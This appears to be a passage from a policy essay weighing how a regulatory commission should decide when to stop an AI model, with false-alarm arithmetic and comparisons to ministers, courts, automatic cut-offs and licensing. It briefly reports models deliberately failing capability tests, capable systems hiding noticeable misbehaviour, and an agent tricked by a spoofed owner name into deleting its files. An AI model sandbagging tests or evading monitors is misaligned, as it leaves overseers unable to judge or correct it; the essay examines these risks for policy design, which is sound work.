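Suppose, for illustration, that C is $600 million and L is $100 billion. The threshold is then 0.6 per cent. If the commission stopped a model each time the probability just reached that level, it would make about 166 needless stops for every real emergency. Together, the needless stops would cost about as much as the disaster averted. If real emergencies came once in 50 years, the commission would stop a model more than three times a year, which is too often for the power to be called dormant.

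A Governor General seldom faces this problem, because counting seats leaves little room for a false alarm.

The figure of 166 false alarms for each real emergency is a worst case, since some reports would be far more convincing than the threshold requires. It also assumes that every stop succeeds. If only half did, the threshold would double to 1.2 per cent, with about 82 false alarms for each real emergency. C is easy to underestimate because the costs of a stop can outlast it. After the American government halted deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

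Under the American AI Kill Switch Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives has yet to pass, unintended behaviour that causes $100 million in economic damage can justify a shutdown. Leaving deaths aside, spending $600 million to prevent another loss of that size would never be worthwhile, even if the loss were certain. On these figures, a full shutdown would make sense only if the first incident suggested that something much worse was coming.

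Better evidence would reduce the false alarms most. Take 1,000 reports, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of being right, so that six of the dangers are real. Suppose inspectors can restrict a model for two days, at a cost of $30 million, which contains any danger while they test it. The test detects nine in ten real dangers and wrongly flags one in twenty harmless models.

| Policy for 1,000 reports | Full stops | Expected disasters | Total cost |
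|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 6 | $600 billion |
| Stop every time | 1,000 | 0 | $600 billion |
| Restrict, test, and stop if the model fails | About 55 | 0.6 | About $123 billion |

Testing first reduces false alarms to about nine for each real emergency the test catches. If real emergencies still came once in 50 years, the commission would order a full stop about every five and a half years. That is much more often than a Governor General refuses an election, but rare enough that each order would be notable.

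All this depends on a test that the model cannot manipulate. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their own abilities. If the inspectors' test caught only half the real dangers, three disasters would still happen and the total cost would rise to about $360 billion.

The formula would also lead regulators to impose a great many cheap restrictions, because it justifies one costing $30 million when the danger is only 0.03 per cent likely. This may be tolerable if the restrictions are mild enough. When the American road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in 2023, the remedy was a software update that added alerts and restrictions to the Autosteer feature, and every car stayed on the road. Inspectors could handle such measures routinely, leaving the commission to deal with real emergencies.

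Parliament could instead set a higher threshold and let the commission act only when a danger was at least 10 per cent likely. The commission would then make no more than about nine needless stops for each real emergency, but it would do nothing about a 9 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. It would accept an average loss of $9 billion to save $600 million. This could be reasonable if needless stops damaged the commission's reputation so badly that nobody would obey it in a real emergency, but Parliament should then say openly that it accepts the larger average loss for that reason.

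The statute should not contain a percentage, because two honest experts might put the same danger at 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent. The illustrative trigger still roughly follows the arithmetic, requiring less evidence on the first night, when the order has done little harm, and more after a week. Perez also warns that more capable systems may avoid the kinds of misbehaviour people would notice, so fewer warning signs need not mean less danger.

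### Rival designs

A minister's power to stop models would have worked better in the hospital case. A minister who had read the inspectors' report and done nothing could lose office over it, and could not say the decision belonged to somebody else. But in the Tamarack case, the minister would have been part of the government that depended on the model.

Canada could also let a minister issue the same orders as the commission, under the same deadlines. The minister would then be answerable for failing to act, much as a prime minister answers for a request that the Governor General grants. The commission would keep its power for cases in which ministers had their own reasons to wait. There would be more false alarms, because either could start one, but this seems worth accepting to make an elected politician responsible for inaction.

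The next alternative is to have the commission apply to a court for an order. Under American workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal judge to act. With a similar rule, a judge could stop Tamarack on Friday night, and the developer could put its side to someone used to weighing evidence. For a danger that can wait a day, this is probably better than letting the commission act alone, and the illustrative statute could require it. Some dangers cannot wait, and the American Clean Air Act allows for this by letting the environmental regulator issue its own order, for up to 60 days, when going to court is impracticable.

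Automatic triggers avoid the problem of hesitation, and when harm unfolds in minutes, they can act faster than any commission or court. In a chemical plant, sensors shut the process down when a measurement crosses a set limit. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that AI chips could run only while they kept receiving a signal from the authorities, perhaps every minute. Software can also monitor an AI agent's behaviour. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before the agent committed them.

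The difficulty is the number of false alarms. A check that examined 20 models every day and gave a false alarm once in every 1,000 examinations would cause about seven needless shutdowns a year. Nitzberg's signal would also give an attacker a way to turn off every chip that depended on it. Automatic cut-offs are better suited to narrow tasks, such as suspending an agent's access to payments, where a false alarm does little harm.

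An advantage of licensing before release is that nobody depends on the model yet. If delaying a launch cost $60 million instead of $600 million, the same arithmetic would justify a delay at a probability of 0.06 per cent. Licensing also makes the developer prove that the model is safe, and it is the only rival that can act before people copy published weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare it to the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. They argue that reacting after a catastrophe may be too late if an AI system has goals its developers did not intend, but they worry that official procedures may be too slow for the technology.

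A licence would not have helped if Tamarack's fault appeared only in real payment systems. Regulators had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX even though it had passed certification. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends both tests before release and a defined procedure for restricting a model afterwards, which seems right. Good licensing would also help keep stop orders rare, because the commission would have fewer emergencies to deal with.

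The last alternative is to have no shutdown power at all, on the ground that any such power could be attacked or abused. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. Its authors, who are lawyers and technologists, prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

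The danger they describe has occurred in practice. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez also describes an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files when told to by a stranger, who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

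These are good reasons not to give the commission a remote switch. It should instead send a written order to named staff at the developer, who would confirm through another channel that the order was genuine before carrying it out. This would add some minutes, but someone who broke into the commission's computers would not gain direct control of any model. The developer's own shutdown system would still be a target, though developers need such a system anyway.

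The risk of abuse is harder to remove, because a government that filled the commission with its friends could use it against companies it disliked. But that risk would remain without a shutdown law, because a government can turn to other laws, as the American government did with export controls in June 2026.

Barnett and colleagues think it may take an emergency to make governments worried enough to consider halting dangerous AI. Public pressure could be intense by then. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll taken after the incidents of summer 2026, in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. If no statute had been written for the purpose, ministers under that pressure would probably use whatever law they could find.
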